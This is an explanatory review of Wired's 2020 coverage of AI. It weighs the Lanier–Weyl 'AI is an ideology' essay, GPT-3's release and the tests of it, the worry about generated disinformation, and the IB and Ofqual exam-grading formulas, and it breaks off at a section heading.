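# Wired's AI coverage in 2020: GPT-3, the Lanier–Weyl essay and Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google

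## An argument: the essay that called AI an ideology

Wired is an American magazine that covers technology and its effects on culture, the economy and politics. It launched in San Francisco in 1993 and is now part of the publisher Condé Nast. Its 2020 coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) included an essay calling AI an ideology and news reports on the text generator GPT-3, formulas that graded students, police use of facial recognition and Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru.

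Tom Simonite did much of the reporting. He had joined Wired in 2017 and covered AI as a senior writer, according to Talking Biz News. Staff reporters like Simonite work from interviews, documents and their own tests. Outside contributors write Wired's opinion pieces to argue a case, and the magazine prints a notice beneath each piece explaining this.

An algorithm is a fixed set of steps that turns inputs into a result, and it need not involve AI. Most of what people called AI in 2020 was machine learning, which means building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. People usually make these examples, which are called training data. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, developers collect photographs that people have labelled and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A large language model is fitted in the same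 way to very large amounts of text, and learns to predict how a passage continues. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word in each passage serves as the answer.

### The case against "AI"

On 15 March 2020 Wired published *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, an opinion piece by two Microsoft researchers, the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Weyl and Lanier (2020) began with the common fear that China would win the AI race because it collects data without the West's scruples about privacy. They answered that the West's weak point might be the idea of AI itself.

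Lanier and Weyl begin with the term "AI". They argue that it groups technologies by whether people regard the task as intelligent, which changes over time, whereas "nanotechnology" groups them by an objective measure, their scale. Their example is software that transforms faces on screen, which one of the two had introduced through a startup later sold to Google. Fifteen years before the essay, it was called image processing.

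If "AI" names no technique, the same program can be described in other ways. When a program distinguishes cats from dogs, one can say that a machine is learning to see, or that people contributed examples and so rigorously defined, for the first time, what makes a cat look different from a dog. Weyl and Lanier hold that a second description like this is always available, and they prefer it because it keeps human responsibility in view.

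Lanier and Weyl argue that people who supply data and examples online are bartering them for free services, off the books, and are not counted as workers. Wikipedia's articles supply many of the top results in web searches, yet Wikipedia is a poorly funded nonprofit while search companies are among the most valuable in the world. They say China's real advantage is a vast hidden workforce that labels data. They want such people to be recognized and paid, partly for justice, since paid workers gain power and a voice, and partly for efficiency. Contributors who understand the system they contribute to would supply better data, they argue, much as Toyota's factory workers improved production once they understood it.

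Lanier and Weyl define the ideology as the belief that technologies designed by a small technical elite can and should become autonomous and eventually replace much of humanity, instead of complementing it. They compare it to technocracy and centrally planned socialism, which also replace most people's judgement with an elite's systems. Their alternative is Taiwan, where citizens working with the digital minister Audrey Tang had built online tools for deliberating and sharing data.

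Wired disclosed that both authors worked for Microsoft but did not speak for the company. It did not mention that Microsoft owned GitHub and LinkedIn, two of the essay's examples of technology that helps people work together.

### Testing the argument

The essay's claim about the word "AI" is its easiest to defend. Bender (2026), a linguist and long-standing critic of AI marketing, observes that the term still lacks a precise definition and covers systems as unrelated as chess programs, protein-shape predictors and film recommendations. But a loose label proves little by itself. "Medicine" covers both surgery and vaccination, and that doesn't make medicine an ideology. Describing something in a second way also doesn't make the first description false. A surgeon's skill can be described as the work of teachers and earlier patients, and the surgeon can still operate. The cats-and-dogs example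 therefore bears on who deserves credit for a program but doesn't settle what the program can do.

The economic claim needs more evidence than Lanier and Weyl gave it. They note that the technology sector employs less than 10% of American workers, while the leading industries of the 1960s employed 30–40%, and they blame this in part on the philosophy of AI. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper with Weyl among its seven co-authors, makes a stronger case. It distinguishes automation that displaces workers from technology that creates new tasks for them. The two roughly balanced in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but displacement then outpaced the creation of new tasks, and one estimate cited in the paper attributes 50–70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation. However, the paper acknowledges that this automation did not rely on the tools now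 called AI, and it lists other causes, such as the growing market power of large firms. The figures therefore support a worry about automation in general, but they do not show that a belief about AI hollowed out the economy.

The fact that a product depends on your data also doesn't show that its maker owes you a wage. A model may be worthless without its millions of contributors and yet lose almost nothing if any one of them withdraws. In an ordinary market, the price of a contribution depends on how much the model would lose without it, so each person bargaining alone would get close to nothing. Payment on the scale Lanier and Weyl have in mind would require either collective bargaining by contributors or a law obliging companies to pay, and the essay hardly discusses either.

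The comparison with central planning depends on a premise that Weyl and Lanier state in passing, that any replacement of people by machines is "a mirage". If machines can in fact do most human work, the belief that they can is a correct forecast, and Weyl and Lanier are left with a different objection, which may well be sound, to wanting machines to do that work.

The closest thing to a published rebuttal is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), which responds to a related essay, Weyl's *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*. Alexander pointed out that nobody calls themselves a technocrat, and that opponents use the word for people who would say they like evidence-based policy. A similar complaint applies to the Wired essay, which quotes no one who holds the ideology it describes. In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl opened his reply with concessions.

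*How AI Fails Us* repaired that omission by quoting the companies themselves. OpenAI's mission statement speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Siddarth and colleagues take this as proof that the aim of replacing people is real, and they restate the mission as universal central planning. They base the comparison partly on the fact that Soviet planners could not see the details on the ground, and decisions gradually returned to people who could. A system that pursues a few measurable targets from the centre, they argue, will go wrong in the same way. This is a better argument than the one in Wired, but it is an argument against concentrated control, and a machine that replaces workers could in principle be under anyone's control.

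### Training without human examples

Weyl and Lanier expected enthusiasts to object that AI was starting to train itself without people. They replied that this works only for precisely defined problems, such as board games and certain questions in science and mathematics, and that such cases are "rare and not representative of real-world problems".

The best-known case at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any games from human players. It trained on about 5 million games, according to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. The cats-and-dogs redescription hardly applies here, because people contributed only the rules of Go and the engineering.

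In 2025 a similar method became central to language models. A model already trained on human text receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model called R1-Zero that had learned this way, with no human-written solutions to imitate at that stage. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%.

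The word "narrow" no longer fits, because checkable problems turned out to include a great deal of programming, which is paid work on a very large scale, and the famous open conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026. The reply's point about dependence still holds. R1-Zero began as a model fitted to human writing, and people still devise many of the problems and tests. Where there is no easy check, as with the fairness of a policy or the tact of a letter, developers still rely on human judgements or on models fitted to them. Weyl and Lanier were right that AI was built on human data, but they were too quick to infer that whatever machines learned beyond it would stay marginal.

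### Three factual claims

The essay says that, by some estimates, a single human mind has more computational capacity than all the world's computers put together. It cites no source for this. A 2011 report in Popular Science had a similar headline, *All the Digital Data In the World Is Equivalent to One Human Brain*, but it used figures for 2007.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and published his estimates six months after the essay. His main method was to count signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and each cell fires perhaps once a second or less, which gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing up to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than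 10²¹ at under 10%. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer alone performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

The forecasting project AI Impacts (2016) estimated that the world's computers could together perform between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2015, though it has since marked that figure as out of date. On Carlsmith's central guess, that was enough for at least 200,000 brains. AI Impacts also collected published estimates for the brain, which ran as high as 10²⁵. The essay's claim holds for estimates at the high end of that range, but at the median of 10¹⁸ it is wrong by a factor of hundreds.

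Weyl and Lanier added that this was unlikely to change soon because chips were improving more slowly, but companies bought more chips. By January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI computing at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a processor that can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. None of this shows that machines think as people do, and Carlsmith stressed that hardware is useless without the software, which may be very hard to create. But the same caution applies to Weyl and Lanier, who used a hardware comparison to support the "centrality of human value".

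The second claim is that almost half of Taiwan's population had joined a national platform for governing and sharing data. The figure appears to come from Join, a government website. Tang has said that Join had more than 10 million unique visitors in a country of 23 million, which is about 43%. Visiting a website is much less than joining a system of data governance. Tang drew much the same distinction, calling these visits a shallower commitment than that of the 7,000 or so volunteer programmers in the civic movement g0v. Join is best known for petitions, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* explains; a proposal with 5,000 supporters gets an official discussion. The longer deliberations that the essay admired belong more to vTaiwan, a separate g0v project. In the National Development Council's *2020 Survey of Citizen Participation on the Public Policy Participation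 Platform*, 81.7% of Join's registered members had visited ten times or fewer, and 19.7% only once.

The essay's third claim is that even in chess and mathematics, people working with AI usually beat AI by itself. This was true of chess in the mid-2000s, when amateurs with ordinary computers won tournaments open to any mixture of people and machines. By 2020 chess programs were so strong that a human partner could add little in most games. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. The essay's "usually" was therefore too strong, and if the pattern holds, the team's advantage shrinks as AI improves.

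### The idea after 2020

Lanier had been making the argument for years. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he used translators as his example. Translation software depends on collections of their work, while the profits go to whoever runs the computers. He compared this to building pyramids for a god when the real beneficiary is an elite.

Lanier published his best-known version of the argument in April 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models famous, in a New Yorker essay called "There Is No A.I." Despite the title, he thought the technology could be dangerous. He told the interviewer Florence Read that people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves, and that, unlike his colleagues, he thought the way people describe the technology affects how well they can handle it. The essay proposed "data dignity", in which the system would trace whose work had mattered most when a model produced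 something valuable, so that those people could receive credit and perhaps money.

A related but more academic argument appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2025. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to see large models primarily as intelligent agents, and groups them with writing and other inventions that let people draw on what others have learned. James Evans, one of its four authors, had also worked on *How AI Fails Us*. The *Science* paper drops the talk of ideology, which makes its argument easier to defend. The argument fits a chatbot that answers questions from the written record better than it fits a system that plans and carries out a long task by itself, and much of the industry has moved towards the latter. *How AI Fails Us* has the same problem, because it counted Copilot, then an assistant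 that suggested code to a programmer, among the systems that build on human abilities, and such assistants have since become agents that can complete whole programming jobs.

Both lines of argument continued into 2026. In a May 2026 podcast, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, Lanier still described AI as a collaboration of human data. He called a universal basic income unstable and proposed an economy in which people earn from what they contribute to AI. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, told Fortune (2026) that steering technology towards complementing people had been his "bugbear for almost two decades".

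Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported that November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Nearly half a million books are covered, at about $3,000 each. The settlement falls well short of the payment for data that Weyl and Lanier wanted, because it compensates only for how Anthropic obtained the books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought copies was fair use, so under that ruling a company that bought one copy of a novel would owe its author nothing further, however much it earned from its model. The payment happens once, gives authors no say in how anyone builds the next model, and leaves out everyone whose contribution was a web page or a labelled photograph. The settlement does weaken one practical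 objection to paying for data, since it required a list of several hundred thousand works and a way to pay their rights holders.

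## Hands-on trials: GPT-3's release and reception

In May 2020, two months after Wired ran the Lanier–Weyl essay, OpenAI described a large language model called GPT-3. By July, outsiders were typing requests into GPT-3 and posting the results, and Wired's staff were trying it too.

### How GPT-3 worked

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of different sizes. GPT-3 was the largest, with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a passage, GPT-3 computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats.

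Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. These examples affect what the model predicts next but leave its parameters unchanged. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples.

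In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3 had to supply the last word of a passage. The sample prompt begins with a solved example: Alice is friends with Bob and goes to visit her friend ____, and an arrow leads to the answer, "Bob". In the next line George buys a ball, a glove and a ____, and the prompt stops at the arrow. The natural answer is "bat". The solved example shows that exactly one word is missing; without it, "new pair of shoes" would also fit. GPT-3 answered 76.2% of these questions correctly with no examples and 86.4% with several, but only 72.5% with one, perhaps because it needed more than one to pick up the pattern.

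Wired wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 had learned from almost a trillion words, and in 2021 that it had learned from almost half a trillion. Both numbers probably come from the GPT-3 paper. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held nearly a trillion words before OpenAI filtered it. The filtered pages, together with books, Wikipedia and other web text, came to 499 billion tokens, or about 350 billion words at the paper's average of 0.7 words per token. Training used only 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words, and even that count includes repeats because the model went through Wikipedia more than three times. Wired's first figure was more than four times the number of words used in training.

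### Could people spot its articles?

Brown and colleagues also tested whether readers could recognise GPT-3's writing. They showed each model three earlier news articles, then had it write an article of about 200 words for each of 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site Newser. A program selected the outputs so that nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged which were which.

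Readers who were asked whether a person or a model had written an article were right 52% of the time about GPT-3's articles, when guessing would have scored 50%. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model, and 86% with a deliberately bad model that the researchers included to check that readers were paying attention. In a second test, which used articles of about 500 words and Reuters stories for comparison, readers were again right 52% of the time.

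These readers were judging style, and Brown and colleagues point out that factual errors could give a generated article away. The article that fooled the most people, about a split in the United Methodist Church, says that a tenth of the church's members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Brethren actually merged with the Methodists that year. An editor who checked an encyclopedia would have caught the mistake, but only 12% of the verdicts on the article were correct.

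### The July demonstrations

In June, OpenAI opened a limited commercial service in which approved users sent prompts to its computers and received text back. It did not publish the model itself. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020) described the company as "drip-feeding" access to selected people and planning a paid product for later in the year. The users were mostly entrepreneurs, investors and programmers, and in July their results spread across Twitter.

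Wired covered the excitement on 22 July in *Did a Person Write This Headline?* (Simonite, 2020). The article opened with the entrepreneur Sharif Shameem, who had typed a short description of a to-do list app and received working code within seconds. When he asked for a button that looked like a watermelon, GPT-3 wrote code for a pink circle with a green border and the word "watermelon". His videos prompted gloomy predictions about programmers' jobs, but he expected his tool to create coding work. An investor, Delian Asparouhov, gave GPT-3 the start of a memo about a health care investment, and it continued with a discussion of the regulatory hurdles.

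A Wired reporter had GPT-3 write his obituary, using newspaper obituaries as examples in the prompt. GPT-3 reproduced the format reliably and named some of his real past employers, but it also invented a fatal climbing accident and the names of surviving relatives.

Simonite also reported offensive outputs. OpenAI had already measured some of the biases behind them. When Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a", it was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. Inserting "competent" increased the imbalance.

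Two people in the article urged caution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tweeted that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 sometimes made very silly mistakes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Simonite that GPT-3 had no internal model of the world, "or any world", and so could not do reasoning that required one. In her trials it struggled with analogies but wrote fun horoscopes. She compared the reaction to the "Eliza effect", named after a simple 1960s chatbot that some users came to believe was intelligent and empathetic.

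### What the trials could establish

Shameem's videos showed that GPT-3 could write a small working program, but not how often it would succeed. Someone whose prompts worked one time in ten would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and could post only the successes. Simonite made the same point, noting that people were more likely to tweet the system's successes than its failures. The news-article test is better evidence because the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and counted every result.

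The obituary is a weaker example of fabrication than it looks. Its subject was alive, so any obituary had to invent a death, in this case a climbing accident. The invented relatives are a better example, since GPT-3 could have left them out and nothing in the text marked them as less certain than the employers.

Failures can mislead too. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3*, ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story five times each to show how much the quality of the output depended on the prompt's wording. He concluded that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher whose GPT-3 parodies of Harry Potter appear in Simonite's article, made the same point in a tweet: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, 2020).

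The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of language models, were not persuaded. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts in August. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) describes six of the model's failures. The best known is a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

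To their credit, Marcus and Davis also released the full set of tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 trials, of which they count 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless", because they designed the questions to be hard and dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly. So neither the tests nor the tweets can show how often GPT-3 succeeds or fails.

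The full list helps explain the grape juice failure. When the glass contained bleach or suntan lotion, GPT-3's most probable continuation put the drinker in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked both as successes. The model may have been predicting harm from the way the story was told, regardless of what was in the glass. If so, the successes are less impressive than they seem, and the failure is less strange, since a story that mentions that you can't smell your drink usually ends badly.

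Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that GPT-3 would do better with better prompts. When they recast the story as a multiple-choice question, GPT-3 chose the correct answer, that the mixture was safe. One correct answer to a question with two options is poor evidence of knowledge, since guessing would be right half the time. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is a strong objection to relying on GPT-3, because a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell a good prompt from a bad one. It is weaker as a guide to later models, because if some wording brings out an ability, further training may make that ability dependable. A later version of GPT-3 gave clearly right answers to four of the six published prompts, although by then the prompts had been online long enough to end up in its training data.

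Marcus and Davis went too far in likening GPT-3's method to "a massive act of cutting and pasting". Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 on several kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 problems of each kind. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculating. But accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and below 10% with five, so GPT-3 had not learned a general method of addition either.

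### Mitchell's objection in 2026

Mitchell's remark to Wired combined a claim about GPT-3's internal workings with a conclusion about what it could do. The claim depends on what "world model" means. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she uses the term for a compact internal representation of things and their causes that an agent can use without much effort, not a large store of statistical associations.

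Some of the best evidence for world models comes from board games. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and altering those numbers changed which moves it predicted. Other researchers think such networks rely on many narrow rules of thumb. Reviewing this work in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell accepted that there was some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains, but found no strong evidence yet of abstract ones in large language models. Marcus took a harsher view in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025).

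Her conclusion about reasoning has been a less reliable guide to later systems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which tasks computers cannot solve efficiently, even approximately. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, and that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said it introduces a completely new construction. Either the system that found the proof had a model of the mathematical objects involved, or reasoning of this kind does not require one, in which case the lack of a world model is much weaker evidence about what a machine can do than Mitchell implied.

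This doesn't show that she was wrong about GPT-3, which predicted text and had no further training in solving problems. Developers have since added such training. Brown and colleagues had themselves written that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits, and they suggested learning goals from people, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and adding images, all of which later became standard.

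Mitchell's current position is more careful than the sentence Wired quoted. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that AI does not think or reason as humans do and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. Both claims are compatible with an AI finding a proof through an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

### Invented facts and programmers' jobs

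Models in 2026 still invent facts, though some do so far less than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said it didn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. These percentages exclude questions the models answered correctly, so they don't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. Argon's score suggests that language models can avoid frequent guessing, though the obituary might have led a reader to think otherwise.

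The evidence on Shameem's forecast about jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Neither result is specific to programmers. Shameem was right that people would use such tools to make more software, but that doesn't tell us how many people employers will hire to make it.

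### The "scariest deepfake"

Wired also responded to GPT-3 with a forecast, *AI-Generated Text Is the Scariest Deepfake of All*, which Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote about three months before the 2020 US election. Many experts had expected a wave of faked videos, but it had not come. DiResta, who studied online manipulation, thought that generated text would be harder to detect than faked video and much more likely to become widespread.

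Simeone (2021) quotes DiResta's argument at length in *'The Scariest Deepfake of All'*. The argument starts with how people catch fakes. Someone can expose an edited photograph by finding the original, but generated text has no original. Investigators often catch fake commenters because many accounts post the same phrases, but a language model can word every comment differently. DiResta's main fear was that someone could use this to "manufacture a majority opinion".

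Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, found that synthetic text had no impact on that election, and that well-known political accounts and ordinary users spread most of the misleading stories. Propagandists had little access to the best models and would have had to check the output by hand. Platforms also detect fake accounts by their behavior, which better prose does not hide. But the lack of access was temporary. In 2021 Wired's *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now* covered a six-month trial at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The trial suggested that GPT-3 could amplify some forms of deception, though it was not as good as the best human propagandists.

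Later studies support DiResta's expectation about volume. Researchers ran a detector over 15.9 million articles from 3,074 news sites and found that, between January 2022 and May 2023, the share flagged as machine-written rose from 0.38% to 2.01% on misinformation sites and from 0.91% to 1.46% on mainstream ones. They had set the detector to wrongly flag about 1% of human-written articles, so the starting levels mean little, but false positives alone can't explain the rise on misinformation sites. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. Afterward, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

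It is unclear whether this changes many minds. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that the hard part of disinformation has always been distributing it, and that AI only makes the writing cheaper. This is a good objection to worries about fake news sites, which still have to find readers, but it is weaker for the fake commenters DiResta described, who reply to posts that people are already reading. DiResta later told the Columbia Journalism Review that this "reply guy" was the most common type of AI-run fake account on X, and that such accounts can make an opinion look more widespread than it is.

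## Systems in use: exam grades and police facial recognition

In July 2020, while demonstrations of GPT-3 were spreading on Twitter, Wired reported on a much simpler system, a formula that had just set final grades for the International Baccalaureate (IB) diploma, a two-year high school programme that more than 170,000 students took that year. The foundation that runs the programme had cancelled its exams in March because of Covid-19.

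### The International Baccalaureate

Written exams usually account for most of an IB student's final grade. According to Wired's *Meet the Secret Algorithm That's Keeping Students Out of College* (2020), the foundation instead predicted each result from the student's coursework marks, the grades teachers had predicted and the school's past results. Where a school had too little history, the foundation used pooled data from other schools. It did not publish the formula or name the outside organisation that developed it.

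New York University offered Anahita Nagpal, an 18-year-old in Germany, a premed place and a scholarship that depended on her IB results, but she scored lower than expected. A visual arts teacher at an American school said all but one of her 15 students had received lower grades than she had predicted, and four had missed out on college places. Gulf Times' *Global exam grading algorithm under fire for suspected bias* describes a Colorado student who failed high-level Spanish, her native language.

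These cases don't show that the formula was faulty. Wired spoke to people with a grievance, and teachers' predictions tend to be generous, so some students would have fallen short of them in ordinary exams too. In RealClearPolicy's excerpt of the story, *The Secret Algorithm Keeping Students Out of College* (2020), Nagpal says her place and scholarship had been withdrawn, but Wired's fuller text adds that NYU later told her it had not decided.

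The foundation replied that it had checked the system against five years of results and that the average score was slightly higher than in 2019. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a formula can produce the right number of top grades and give them to the wrong students. Wired acknowledged that outsiders could hardly judge the system without seeing the formula and its data, which makes secrecy the best-supported complaint in the article. According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the foundation denied that its model was an algorithm, although any fixed formula that turns marks into grades is one. In August the foundation raised some grades and lowered none.

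### How Ofqual's model worked

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had the same problem with A levels, which students take at 18 and universities use to select applicants. Unlike the IB foundation, Ofqual published its method, but only on 13 August, the day students got their results. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) is 319 pages long.

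For each subject, schools submitted a teacher-assessed grade for every student, meaning the grade the student would probably have received in the exam. They also ranked their students from strongest to weakest, because research suggests that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting exact grades. Ofqual then calculated what share of a school's students should reach each grade or better:

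P = c + r(q − p)

- c is the share who reached that grade at the school over the previous three years.
- p is the share of those past students who would have reached it if they had made average national progress since their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.
- q is the same prediction for the students of 2020.
- r is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records, in the past group or the current one, whichever is lower.

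The difference q − p estimates how much stronger or weaker this year's students are than earlier ones, and r reduces the adjustment when records are missing.

A hypothetical school had 20 history students in 2020 and 60 over the previous three years. GCSE records exist for 16 of the 20 and 54 of the 60, so r is 0.8.

| | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above | D or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
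| Past results (c) | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Prediction for past students (p) | 5% | 20% | 45% | 75% | 90% |
| Prediction for 2020 students (q) | 5% | 25% | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| Result (P) | 5% | 24% | 58% | 84% | 99% |
| Students, out of 20 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 20 |

At B or above, the calculation is 50 + 0.8 × (55 − 45) = 58%, or 11.6 students, which rounds to 12. The students, in the order their teachers ranked them, get one A*, four As, seven Bs, five Cs and three Ds. The student ranked sixth gets a B even if her teachers gave her an A and her own GCSE results were outstanding. Finally, Ofqual could move students close to a grade boundary to bring national results into line with its predictions.

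Tim Paulden, a governor of Exeter Mathematics School, found a subtler fault. Both p and q assume average progress, so the formula can underestimate students at schools where progress is faster. Paulden's *A cutting re-mark* describes a hypothetical school whose students usually average a C at A level when their GCSEs point to a D. If a stronger year's GCSEs point to a C, the school can reasonably expect a B average, but the formula preserves only about two-thirds of the school's usual one-grade advantage.

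The formula could also give a student a fail at a school where nobody had failed in three years. Paul Taylor explained in the London Review of Books (2020) that the formula could require the school's lowest-ranked student to fail even if the predicted share of fails amounted to less than one student.

### Small classes and private schools

A few students' results are a poor guide to the next year's, so Ofqual did not apply the formula to the smallest classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean, an average weighted toward the smaller number, of the current class size and the number of past entries from the school in that subject. Below 5, students kept their teacher-assessed grades. Above 15, Ofqual used only the teachers' ranking. In between, it mixed the two. For a class of 6 with 18 past students, the harmonic mean is 9, and the teachers' grades counted for 60%.

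Teachers usually gave higher grades than the formula did, so students in small classes had an advantage, and private schools have more small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, from 43.9% to 48.6%. It rose by 2.0 points at comprehensives and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

Paulden suggested that larger classes "took the hit" to make up for this generosity. But Ofqual had considered lowering those classes' grades to compensate and decided to let national results rise instead. Even in maths, where most schools had large entries, results were slightly above the national prediction. Students in large classes did lose ground relative to those in small ones, which matters when both compete for the same university places.

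### The reversal

Ofqual lowered 39.1% of teacher-assessed A-level grades, about 281,000, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Teenagers protested in Westminster, and on 17 August the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, abandoned the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student instead received the higher of the teacher-assessed and calculated grades. According to the London Review of Books, this made about 15,000 students eligible for places at universities that no longer had room for them.

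Wired's August article *Skewed Grading Algorithms Fuel Backlash Beyond the Classroom* placed the dispute within a wider reaction against automated decisions. It drew on critics including the law professor Lilian Edwards; Deborah Raji, who studies audits of AI systems; and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), O'Neil had warned about formulas that are opaque, widely used and harmful. That description fits the IB's formula well but Ofqual's less neatly, because Ofqual published its method, though too late for outsiders to find the faults before students received their grades.

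As Paulden stressed, the model contained no machine learning, so it was not AI in the usual sense. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the government itself had told Ofqual to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

Ofqual also had good reason to adjust the teachers' grades, which were on average about half a grade higher than the 2019 results. Without adjustment, 37.7% of entries would have received an A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. When teachers set the grades again in 2021, the share at A or above reached 44.8% across the UK.

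Ofqual's adjustment was often inaccurate, even if some adjustment was needed. In Ofqual's test on 2019 results, the model predicted the exact A-level grade between 27% and 68% of the time, depending on the subject. Even those figures overstate the model's accuracy, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and instead ranked students by their actual exam marks, which nobody had in 2020. Ofqual pointed out that ordinary marking is inconsistent too, and that in 51 of 55 subjects more than 90% of predictions were within one grade, excluding schools with fewer than 10 entries. But a student whose university offer depends on an A can lose the place if the prediction is one grade too low. Duong, in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, calculated that even if only a quarter of the A-level grades were wrong, that would be 180,000 of them. Nobody has a comparable figure for the teachers' grades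 that replaced them.

### Were disadvantaged students treated worse?

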